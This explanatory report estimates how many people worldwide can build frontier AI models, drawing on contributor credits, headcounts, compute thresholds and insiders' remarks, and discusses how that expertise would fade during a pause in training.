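# How many people can build frontier AI, and how fast that expertise would fade

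## What does building a frontier AI model require of people?

A frontier AI model is one that ranks among the most capable when its developers finish it. Most are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from trillions of examples. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A model stores what it learns in its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that computers adjust a little at a time. Most of the adjusting happens in a large training run, a continuous job that uses thousands of AI chips or more for weeks or months.

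People have to plan that job and fix it when it goes wrong, and only a small fraction of the world's software engineers have ever done so. Their number matters to proposals for a pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to training more capable models. If a pause lasted for decades, the know-how might fade even if the papers and chips survived. Anyone who wanted to restart would then have to relearn the skills or, in the extreme case of uninvention, work them out again from scratch.

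### A training run from beginning to end

Developers rarely release the data and decisions behind their models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. That model competes with the better freely downloadable models but not with the very best models overall, so it is not quite a frontier model. As far as outsiders can tell, though, a frontier run goes through the same stages.

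The work starts with data. The largest K2 model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Much of this was synthetic text that the team had generated for training. Data engineers gather the material, strip out duplicates and junk, and remove anything that would give away the answers to later tests. Their hardest judgement is how much of each kind of data to use, and intuition is a poor guide. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a manual from Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, reports that adding scientific papers doesn't improve a model and can make small models worse. The likely reason is that papers are specialised and narrow in style.

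The next stage is small-scale testing, because nobody can afford to try every idea on the full model. Research engineers train miniature versions, change one thing at a time and keep a change only if it helps. It is hard to know whether a result on a small model will hold on a large one. The K2 Team had planned to use a batch of about 67 million tokens for each step (one adjustment of the parameters), close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a similar amount of data. It tried scaled-down versions of that batch on three small models. Halving the batch cut the training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On text held back from training, the gain was about 1 per cent at best, and one of the three models got very slightly worse. The team had only this mixed evidence to go on when it decided to halve the batch, which looks like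 a reasonable decision.

The largest projects also need large test runs. In a discussion quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff recalled "a number of very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5, the company's 2025 model.

Choosing the model's size is partly a textbook matter. For a computing budget C, the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D both grow as roughly the square root of C, a result by Hoffmann and colleagues that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises:

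N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

Four times the computing power calls for a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text. By this rule, a model with 70 billion parameters should get about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. But Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The rule gets the most out of a training budget, but a developer also pays every time someone uses the model, and small models cost less to run. The right size therefore depends on a forecast of how much people will use the model, and no formula provides that forecast.

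Optimisation specialists then set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The K2 Team found the best rate fell with the square root of model size, so a model four times larger needs about half the rate. The run lead brings all these decisions together and must be able to plan and direct a large training run, rather than contribute only a part of it. Mistakes at this point are expensive. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, after a trillion tokens, about a tenth of the way through.

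Once the main run begins, systems engineers do more of the work. They split one model across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step without long waits, and a setup that works on a few machines may work badly on many. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when the builders of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, went from 16 machines to 60, processing speed fell by over a fifth. At one point their data loader needed more than eight hours to start. OpenAI had similar trouble on a larger scale with GPT-4.5, which required more computing power than any single cluster could provide, so the team trained it across several. Early on, the projected finish was around two years away, but it came closer as engineers fixed faults during the run.

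Hardware fails throughout training, and sometimes the loss jumps suddenly, which engineers call a loss spike. The standard remedy is to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, and its software restarted the run automatically after most faults. In 40 cases the team went back further than the latest checkpoint, once by 4,217 steps.

Somebody has to diagnose a problem in training before choosing a remedy. OpenAI built tools to distinguish hardware faults from corruption and from bugs in its own code, but a member of the GPT-4.5 team still guessed that about half of the moments that looked really bad turned out to be fine. First diagnoses can also mislead. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's engineers suspected that a spike meant the learning rate was too high, but they later stabilised the training by another method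 and kept the rate that their calculations had predicted. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to odd stretches of data, such as a single token repeated over and over. It also reports duplicated texts that made the loss dip 16 times in each phase of training. Mellum 2's developers judged the duplicates awkward to remove and left them in.

This work falls to people who know the whole system. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list 24 people under "training run babysitting" for the main run. Fifteen of the 18 core contributors to pretraining (the main run and its preparation) are on that list, so the people in charge did much of the monitoring themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for similar breadth in a job advertisement on Built In, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*. The job combines hardware debugging, experimental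 design and launch coordination, and during launches the team deals with problems "that can't wait for tomorrow".

The main run produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant, and post-training turns it into one. The K2 Team made five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, office-type knowledge work, use of software tools, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It trained each by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. The team then merged the five into one model, tested it for weaknesses and trained it on worked examples to fix them, all in about 13 days of computing. Reinforcement-learning researchers do this work with evaluators and, at OpenAI in 2023, with people who managed the data from human raters. They have to decide which behaviour to reward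 and notice when a recipe that worked on one model fails on another. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding instead.

### What is on paper and what is in people's heads

A bread recipe gives the flour in grams and the oven temperature. It might also say to knead until the dough is smooth, but a beginner won't know when to stop, and a baker who does know would struggle to explain how. The recipe is an example of codified knowledge, which is know-how recorded in papers, code, logs or manuals. The baker's feel for dough is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice or personal contact and have not written down. Tacit knowledge makes up a substantial part of expertise in fields as different as manufacturing and drug discovery, according to research cited in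 *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026).

The K2 run contains both kinds. The team has published the exact rule by which its software detected a bad spike and restarted the run. That rule was not enough near step 199,555, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software went back to step 199,500, but the spike returned at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far, and it stopped recurring only after a return to step 196,000. Shortly afterwards the run got stuck again, restarting more than forty times from step 200,500 until going back another 500 steps solved the problem. The team had deliberately put no limit on such loops, so that repeated failure would alert an engineer, who then decides how far to rewind. An engineer who has seen many spikes presumably decides better than one who has only read about them,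 though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Unwritten know-how can be written down. The K2 Team recorded part of what its engineers learned when it described the incident, and Hugging Face wrote its playbook to record what research papers leave out. Much still goes unrecorded. Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that "most of the decisions that actually mattered never make it into the final paper".

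Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for the combined choices about model size, data proportions and tricks. Companies there pay very large salaries to people who know a rival's recipe and remember which experiments failed, according to a report by the technology outlet 36Kr that 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) carried as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Such salaries suggest that reading the published papers is a poor substitute for experience building the models, although they may also reflect companies' haste.

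### Who counts as an expert

The people who might build a frontier model form groups, each contained in the next:

- **Run leads** can plan and direct a large training run. Jakub Pachocki is a named example: OpenAI credited him as overall lead of GPT-4's pretraining, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we wouldn't be here without him", as Analytics India Magazine reported in 2023.
- **Frontier specialists** have worked on at least one frontier run, perhaps only on its data, its networking or its post-training. All run leads belong here, but most specialists have never directed a run.
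- **Trainable engineers** include the specialists and also competent people who have built smaller models or run large computing systems, and who could learn the rest on the job.
- **The wider machine-learning workforce** takes in everyone who develops or applies such systems for a living, most of whom have never trained a large model.

In the strict sense, the expertise pool is everyone who could help build a frontier model at a given date without long retraining. It includes run leads, frontier specialists, and engineers who would need only a short apprenticeship. What counts as short is a matter of choice, so the pool has no exact boundary.

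Published numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which group they describe, and three that differ enormously could all be right. A recruiter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, though recruiters benefit financially when such people are scarce. In a May 2024 interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin introduced Anthropic's head of training as the manager of over 40 people, which is a count of specialists at one company. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. That is a minimum for a 2024 model, and it excludes the extra staff Hugging Face would add for post-training or for handling images.

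### The pool as a stock with flows

The size of the pool at any date depends on who has entered it and who has dropped out:

pool next year = pool this year + newcomers + relearners − attrition − skill decay

People become run leads or frontier specialists by taking part in real training runs, since courses cover only what has been written down. Hugging Face calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model once a year.

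Attrition is the loss of people who can build frontier AI through death, retirement or a change of career. A change of employer does not count. 36Kr reported that Seed, the model-building group of the Chinese company ByteDance, lost nearly 70 core technical staff in a single year. But anyone who left to join a rival laboratory or found a new one still had the expertise, so their departure did not reduce the total number of people who can build frontier AI.

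Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability during a period without practice. The person is still available but can no longer do the job as well. Unlike a death, skill decay is at least partly reversible, and relearning a skill usually takes less time than learning it the first time. Decay can also move someone between groups without removing them from the pool. For example, a former run lead may no longer be able to direct a run but can still look after its data.

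If large training runs were halted, universities could still produce machine-learning graduates, so the wider workforce might even grow, but nobody new would gain experience of a frontier run. The number of people with that experience could then only fall. How fast it fell would depend on their ages, what other work they found, and whether the halt still allowed smaller runs on which they could stay in practice.

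## How has the number of people building frontier models grown since 2017?

Nobody keeps a register of people who can build frontier models. The available substitutes are counts of model-paper authors, company staff, organisations with very large training runs, and authors at a leading research conference. All four have risen steeply, but at very different speeds.

A doubling time makes the speeds comparable. If a number grows from N₀ to N₁ over t months, then

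doubling time = t / log₂(N₁ / N₀)

A group that grows from 10 to 80 people in 36 months has doubled three times, so its doubling time is 12 months.

### Authors of model papers

Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors. By July 2025, Google's paper on Gemini 2.5 had 3,295, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*, which cites the technology site Ars Technica. The number of authors grew 412-fold in about 97 months, doubling every 11 months on average.

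The doubling time depends heavily on which paper comes last in the series. *When a Paper Has 1000 Authors* (Guo, Song and Zhang, 2025) gives author counts for 17 model papers from February 2023 to June 2025. The paper on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had 194 authors, and ending the series there stretches the doubling time to 20 months. DeepSeek's author lists also shrank slightly in 2024, from 157 names in May to 143 in December. Meta's grew from 14 for its first Llama model to 559 for Llama 3 17 months later, and it's hard to believe that Meta's supply of experts grew 40-fold in that time.

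Much of the increase comes from crediting more kinds of work. The Chinese company Alibaba listed 47 authors on the first paper about its Qwen models in 2023 and 178 on the Qwen 3 paper in 2025, but it put 118 of those 178 in a second tier. The remaining 60 core authors are only 28 per cent more than the original 47, although the comparison is rough because the first paper had a single tier. DeepSeek R1 had 18 core authors. Google applied the "core" label more broadly, giving it to 714 authors on the first Gemini paper.

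Particle physicists have long credited people this way, and a 2015 paper from the Large Hadron Collider had 5,154 authors. Thousands of people may well have contributed to Gemini 2.5, but the author list doesn't show how many of them belong to the expertise pool.

### Staff at the leading companies

Company headcounts don't depend on deciding who deserves credit, but they include people who have nothing to do with training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps a database of reported staff numbers. Its first figure for OpenAI is 52 people in 2016, from the organisation's tax filing. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year, according to the news outlet The Information. From 2016 to 2023, its staff doubled about every 22 months on average.

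Anthropic has grown much faster. The Information counted 85 employees at the start of 2023, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which drew on the company's registration filing, reported about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount therefore doubled every seven or eight months on average. But Anthropic is an extreme case and started from a very small base.

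*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose over a year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 per cent of Anthropic's openings and 7 per cent of OpenAI's in March 2026. If Anthropic's whole staff had the same mix as its openings, about 640 of its 5,300 employees would be in research. This is only an illustration, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and some of the engineers who keep training runs going probably fall outside the research category.

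The mix of existing staff has changed less. Technical teams fell from 61 to 56 per cent of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's own study. Applying those shares to the headcounts at the end of 2024 and in September 2026 gives roughly 570 and 3,000 technical staff. The dates of the shares and headcounts don't match exactly, but the figures imply that technical staff doubled about every nine months, compared with a little over eight months for the whole company. Sales hiring therefore explains little of Anthropic's growth so far. A bigger problem than the dates is that "technical" includes many engineers who build products and have never worked on a training run.

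Hiring from rivals causes a different error, because it raises a company's headcount without adding to the number of people worldwide who can build frontier models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's own study, found that juniors made up a smaller share of its technical hires than before. According to 凤凰网, their share fell from 27 to 9 per cent. Some of the experienced recruits must have come from other AI companies.

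Many of the new staff have also had little time to learn. The investor Paul Kedrosky put the median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This follows almost automatically from the growth rate, because if a company doubles in nine months and few people leave, half its staff arrived in that time. Some of them brought experience from elsewhere, but newcomers count the same in a headcount as people who have worked on five frontier runs.

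Comparisons between companies are even rougher. Epoch AI counts everyone at OpenAI but only the main AI division, Google DeepMind, at Google. Its figures therefore include OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters but may leave out people who do the same jobs elsewhere in Google. Google also formed the division by merging two research groups, which made it larger without creating any experts. Epoch AI warns that reported numbers can be months old when they appear, which matters a good deal for a company that doubles in size in eight months.

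### Organisations with very large training runs

Another approach is to count the organisations that have trained a model with at least a given amount of computation. A common threshold is 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion calculations) over a model's entire training. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about twice that amount.

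No organisation had trained a model above the computation threshold in 2017. By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Inflection had. Epoch's list of 33 models above the threshold, which runs to about mid-2025, includes 12 developers, so the number of developers doubled about every nine months. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Epoch's estimates of a model's computation from its test scores were typically wrong by a factor of about two. Estimates from a model's size and training data are more reliable, but Epoch still rates its estimate for the Saudi oil company Aramco's model as low-precision, and that estimate is only about a tenth above the threshold.

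A fixed compute threshold also gets easier to cross every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year. They forecast that the number of models above 10^25 operations would rise from about 30 in April 2025 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. But when they counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. If these forecasts hold, many more developers will reach a scale that used to be exceptional, but the group at the front will hardly grow.

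The largest estimate on Epoch's list is 4.6 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok-3. Only five of the 12 developers have a model estimated at a tenth of that or more: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Counting the organisations on the list also leaves out DeepSeek, because it trained its models with less computation, even though its engineers plainly have much of the relevant know-how.

### Conference authors and where they work

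NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. It accepted about 680 papers in 2017. At the 2025 ratio of 4.4 authors per paper, those papers would have had about 3,000 authors, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 31 months. Papers probably had fewer authors each in 2017, in which case growth was a little faster.

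Carnegie regards these authors as the elite of the field, but their number has grown roughly eightfold, so being one of them is probably less exclusive than it was. Most belong to the wider machine-learning workforce and have never worked on a frontier training run. The number of conference authors is therefore useful here mainly as a measure of how fast the supply of trained researchers is growing.

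It also gives the best picture of where those researchers are. In 2022, 46 per cent of authors worked in the United States and 27 per cent in China. By 2025 the American share had fallen to 34 per cent and the Chinese share had risen to 41 per cent. For the 2025 figures, Carnegie used AI tools to help classify more than 10,000 authors, whereas the 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample. The different methods could explain some of the change, but a change this large is unlikely to come from them alone.

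If the total number of authors grew at its long-run rate, it more than doubled in those three years. The number in the United States would then have risen by about two-thirds, even though its share fell, and the number in China would have more than tripled. One reason for China's rise is that more of its graduates stay. Among researchers with a first degree from China, 69 per cent now work there, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The United States still has a net inflow of researchers, and China still has a net outflow.

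Carnegie found that Peking University had replaced Google as the top institution for these authors. That ranking may be a better guide to who publishes than to who can train a large model, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. People with frontier experience are probably distributed differently. Seven of the 12 developers on Epoch's list are American and three are Chinese, and the five with the largest training runs are all American.

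### What growth rate the figures support

| Measure | First and latest figures | Doubling time | Likely error as a guide to the expertise pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of landmark model papers | 8 (2017) to 3,295 (2025) | 11 months | Too fast, because companies now credit more people |
| OpenAI staff | 52 (2016) to 770 (late 2023) | 22 months | Probably too fast, because of sales and support staff |
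| Anthropic staff | 85 (start of 2023) to 5,300 (September 2026) | 7–8 months | Much too fast: an unusual company that hires from rivals |
| Organisations above 10^25 operations | 3 (end of 2023) to 12 (mid-2025) | 9 months | Too fast, because the line gets easier to cross, though it misses efficient developers |
| NeurIPS authors | about 3,000 (2017) to 25,677 (2025) | 31 months | Probably too slow, because the field was already large in 2017 |

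The figures for Anthropic and for organisations start in 2023, so they don't cover the whole period. The other three imply growth of about 30 per cent a year for conference authors, nearly 50 per cent for OpenAI's staff and 110 per cent for paper authors. The expertise pool almost certainly grew more slowly than the number of paper authors. It probably grew faster than the number of conference authors, because NeurIPS was already well established in 2017, when hardly anyone had experience of large language-model runs.

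The pool of people building frontier models has plausibly grown by an average of 30 to 100 per cent a year since 2017, more likely in the lower half of that range. These rates lead to very different totals. Over eight years, growth of 30 per cent a year multiplies a group by about 8, 50 per cent by 26 and 100 per cent by 256. At 50 per cent a year, with few departures, half of the people in the pool at any date would have joined within roughly the previous 20 months.

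## How many people could run a frontier training job today?

Most published estimates of how many people can build a frontier model are below 1,000, but nobody has counted them. The figures come from executives, recruiters and unnamed insiders talking to journalists, often about how hard it is to hire. Labour statistics cover a much larger group. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates the number of AI development jobs in the United States, but presumably few of the people in those jobs have worked on a frontier run.

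A better check comes from developers that credit their staff by role. Their lists suggest that roughly 500 to 1,500 people worldwide now do the core work of frontier training runs, and that perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 people in total have the relevant expertise. Both ranges depend on assumptions about companies that don't publish such lists.

### What insiders say

Naveen Rao, who led AI work at the data company Databricks, has given two answers. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Rao had told the Wall Street Journal there might be only a couple of hundred people with the right experience. That December, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), Rao agreed when the interviewer asked whether there were fewer than 1,000 researchers who could build a new frontier model.

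More figures appeared in 2025, as Meta and its rivals competed for staff. Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* (2025) drew on eight sources, and Goldman's *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (2025) cited several industry insiders. Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025) described the people Meta's chief executive was trying to recruit. The newest figure covers only China and comes from a recruiter called York, whom 36Kr quoted in the September 2026 article carried by 华尔街见闻.

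| Source and date | Wording | Group counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, April 2024 | "a couple hundred people in the world" | People with high-level qualifications and experience in training language models (Rao) |
| The Verge, December 2024 | "Yeah", in reply to "under 1,000" | Researchers who can build a new frontier model (Rao) |
| Reuters, May 2025 | "from a few dozen to around a thousand" | Star researchers and engineers whose work can make or break a model |
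| Goldman, June 2025 | "fewer than 1,000 individuals worldwide" | Research scientists qualified to build the most advanced language models |
| Dow Jones, June 2025 | "a few dozen" courted; "hundreds of potential candidates" discussed | Researchers whom Meta and its rivals wanted to hire |
| 华尔街见闻, September 2026 | "those 200 people" (translated) | People in China who can lead large-scale pretraining |

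The estimates range from a few dozen to 1,000, mostly because these people were describing different groups. The stars in the Reuters article are a small part of any training team. Goldman's figure is for research scientists, so it probably leaves out most of the engineers who keep the hardware and software running. Rao made the same distinction, telling The Verge that scaling up a model takes infrastructure specialists more than AI researchers. He expected the number of infrastructure specialists to grow while top researchers stayed scarce.

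Rao also had something to gain from scarcity, as York did, since Rao was recruiting for Databricks. But recruiters sometimes have a reason to suggest larger numbers. According to 36Kr, one of their pitches is that a researcher who stays at OpenAI may be just one of several hundred top researchers there, but could run a whole business line in China. If OpenAI does have several hundred, a worldwide total below 1,000 may be too low.

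The estimates may not be independent either. Goldman first published the figure of 1,000 in March 2025, but The Verge's interviewer had put the same number to Rao three months earlier, so it may already have been circulating in the industry. The figure is also getting old. If the pool grew by 30 to 50 per cent a year, a ceiling of 1,000 in March 2025 would have risen to between 1,600 and 2,000 by December 2026.

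York's estimate of 200 people in China has some support from a member of ByteDance's personnel staff, who told 36Kr that the company's target list had only a few hundred names when it began hunting for core researchers in 2024. The article names eight main Chinese developers, so York's estimate would give them an average of 25 people each. That seems high if it counts only people who could lead a whole run. OpenAI named 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining, most of them in charge of one part of the work, and only one overall lead. York's 200 probably include people who could lead a major part of a run but have never directed a whole one.

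### What the credits show

Adding up role credits overstates the size of a team because the same person often appears several times. Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023), a blogger's analysis of the GPT-4 credits, lists 815 role entries for 284 people, an average of nearly three each.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits 42 different people with work on the main training run, counting the core contributors and those listed for the computing cluster, training software, hardware checks, optimisation and monitoring of the run. Adding everyone who worked on the pretraining data brings the total to 68. Including those credited for reinforcement learning and alignment, which made up most of the post-training, brings it to about 120, or about three times the number who worked directly on the main run.

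By February 2025 the team was clearly bigger, although OpenAI had changed the categories. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) lists 22 "foundational contributors" and 32 core contributors to scaling, or 54 people. It also lists 31 core contributors to research and about 100 people with smaller roles in research or scaling, which brings the total to about 185. The research lists probably include people who worked only on post-training, so 185 is too high for the main training run, but 54 may leave out some people who mattered to it.

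NVIDIA, which makes most AI training chips, also develops its own models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) credits 21 people with pretraining and 21 with pretraining software. Four are on both lists, which leaves 38 people. Another 24 worked on infrastructure, for a total of 62. A further 40 worked only on NVFP4, a compact way of storing numbers during training, and would bring the total to 102. NVIDIA has an unusual interest in such formats because it sells the hardware that uses them, so 38 to 62 is probably a better guide to other companies. Even that range covers a family of three models rather than a single run.

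Meta's contributor list for Llama 3 doesn't show how many people could run a frontier training job, because it groups people by time spent on the project and doesn't separate data specialists from cluster engineers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines core contributors as people who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, and other contributors as those who worked on it for at least a fifth.

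### A worked estimate

A simple estimate is the number of organisations times the number of people in each who work on the main run. Rao named seven companies that Databricks was competing with for staff: OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. The 36Kr article adds eight Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. That makes 15, compared with 12 developers Epoch AI had listed above 10^25 operations by mid-2025.

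Fifteen is an assumption. It leaves out NVIDIA and the French company Mistral, and some of the companies it includes may not have a model at the frontier at any given moment. The number of people per organisation is also an assumption, since only a few publish usable credits. With 20 to 60 people each:

low case: 15 × 20 = 300

high case: 15 × 60 = 900

This fits neatly with the insiders' figures, but it treats a company such as OpenAI like a much smaller developer. OpenAI already had 42 people on GPT-4's main run and at least 54 in comparable roles on GPT-4.5. Suppose each of the five companies with the largest training runs on Epoch AI's list has between 60 and 185 people doing this work, and each of the other ten organisations has between 20 and 60:

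low case: (5 × 60) + (10 × 20) = 500

high case: (5 × 185) + (10 × 60) = 1,525

The second calculation is more believable because it accounts for the companies' different sizes. Its upper figure for the large companies counts the whole GPT-4.5 research and scaling group. That was too broad in early 2025, but OpenAI has had almost two years to grow, so the figure may now be about right. Some companies also employ more people than one run needs. A ByteDance employee told 36Kr that Seed, ByteDance's model group, keeps two teams of similar ability in core research areas in case a competitor hires one away.

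Some of these people couldn't do the job again without help, which is a reason to treat the high case as generous. A name in the credits shows that someone contributed, but not that they understood the whole system or could repeat the work at a new company. An engineer who fixed one networking fault may be listed alongside the person who designed the network.

Adding up credits from different companies and years would also double-count people who change employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how leading companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. Lilian Weng, for example, worked on GPT-4's pretraining data, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and, according to The Information, was rejoining OpenAI in summer 2026. Multiplying the number of organisations by the current staff at each avoids most of this double-counting, since each person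 normally has one employer at a time.

The number of run leads is harder to estimate. GPT-4's pretraining had one overall lead, but some of the other core contributors could probably have directed the run. If each of the 15 organisations has three such people, there are 45 in the world. If we instead count everyone at the level of GPT-4's core contributors, and each organisation has about 20, there are 300. Both per-organisation figures are assumptions, and the figure of three is little more than a guess, though the resulting total of 45 agrees with the lower end of what Reuters heard, "a few dozen".

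The estimate for all frontier specialists has to include people who work on data and post-training. Applying GPT-4's ratio of three to one to the low case of 500 gives 1,500. The high case already includes many post-training researchers, so doubling it is probably enough. That factor is another assumption, and it gives about 3,000.

### Former staff and smaller projects

People who have worked on a frontier run and then left still have the experience, at least for a while. OpenAI's credits give a rough idea of how many there are. Of the 42 people who worked on GPT-4's main run, 26 also appear in the credits for GPT-4.5, four of them as executives. Another three are among the leaders OpenAI credited for o1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. The remaining 13, or 31 per cent of the 42, appear in neither list.

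Some of those 13 may have been doing other work at OpenAI, and others had probably joined a competitor. Reuters reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited 20 OpenAI employees before announcing Thinking Machines Lab, and had a team of about 60 by May 2025. People who make such moves usually keep building models, so the share of experienced people who have stopped is likely to be well below 31 per cent. If those who have stopped equal 10 to 30 per cent of the current specialists, they add roughly 150 to 900 people.

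The rest of the reserve consists of engineers who have trained models one size smaller. *K2-Horizon* credits 13 core people with pretraining methods and infrastructure, plus five other contributors to pretraining methods. The most demanding of its six runs, judged by computation, was for the 32-billion-parameter model, because every parameter is active for every token. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

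6 × (32.2 billion parameters) × (22 trillion tokens) ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

That is a bit under half of 10^25, and less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. *K2-V2* (2025) credits eight people with training and infrastructure for the team's previous model. Seven of them are among the 13 core people on the new one, and the eighth moved to post-training.

Other open projects have similar or smaller teams. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, credits 14 people with the model's architecture, infrastructure and training methods. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits four people with running the training, analysing its stability, doing the emergency debugging and handling the computing cluster. Japan's *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) lists three people under both infrastructure and pretraining methods.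 One of them, Takashi Kodama, appears in ten of the project's eleven categories. These engineers have seen more of the whole process than many specialists at large companies, though on a much smaller scale.

Nobody has a reliable count of such projects. If between 30 and 100 organisations outside the leading group have 5 to 15 people each with this experience, the arithmetic gives:

low case: 30 × 5 = 150

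high case: 100 × 15 = 1,500

It's uncertain how quickly these people could move up to a frontier run. According to 36Kr, only a few large companies and top laboratories can offer experience with training on 10,000 chips, and very few of their employees get to lead that training. But scarce experience can become more common. Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, had managed more than 4,000 AI chips for model training in 2024, when even experience with 1,000 was rare in China. Investors then rushed to back Liu's start-up.

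The reserve also includes people who run supercomputers or large cloud systems and have never trained a language model. They know how to keep thousands of machines working together, which is a large part of the job, but they don't appear on the contributor lists.

### The likely size of each group

| Group | Plausible range, late 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run leads | 50–300 | Three to 20 people at each of 15 organisations; both figures assumed |
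| Frontier specialists now working on main runs | 500–1,500 | Role credits from OpenAI and NVIDIA, multiplied by an assumed number of organisations |
| All frontier specialists, including data, post-training and former staff | 1,500–4,000 | The previous range, scaled up using GPT-4's credits, plus an assumed number of former staff |
| Trainable engineers, including all specialists | At least 2,000–6,000 | Adds people from smaller projects, but not those who run other large computing systems |
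| Wider machine-learning workforce | More than 25,000, and probably hundreds of thousands | NeurIPS had 25,677 authors in 2025; the larger figure is a guess |

A reasonable working range for the expertise pool, which includes the frontier specialists and part of the reserve, is 2,000 to 5,000 people. "Fewer than 1,000" is still plausible for top research scientists, but it's probably too low as an estimate of everyone who could help build a frontier model.

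The best-supported estimate is that 500 to 1,500 people now work on main runs. It starts from named people in known roles at two companies, and it overlaps with insiders' estimates even after allowing for growth. The estimate for run leads is much weaker, because job titles don't show who could direct a run. A detailed contributor list from one more company, especially Google or Anthropic, could change either range considerably.

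## How much of the know-how is written down, and how fast do newcomers learn it?

A small team with enough chips could now train a good language model largely from published instructions. The public record includes model designs, training settings, working software and daily logs of problems. It has much less on the leading companies' newest methods, and on what to do when a training run goes wrong in a way nobody has described. New companies have still come close to the frontier in about two or three years, but each could hire people who had done similar work.

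### What developers have published

Meta released the most detailed of the early records, publishing all its engineers' notes and the full logbook from training OPT-175B, an open counterpart to GPT-3, in 2021 and 2022. The logbook has 114 pages and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a forum for machine-learning students. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months on 992 chips. When the loss began to climb out of control, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. A reader can copy that remedy, but another model may need different settings.

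*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of European models, notes that developers rarely publish complete logbooks. *BLOOM* (2022), about another open model of GPT-3's size, also points to a full public list of problems. Most were mundane. One or two chips failed each week, and a software bug and a shortage of disk space stopped training for five to ten hours at a time.

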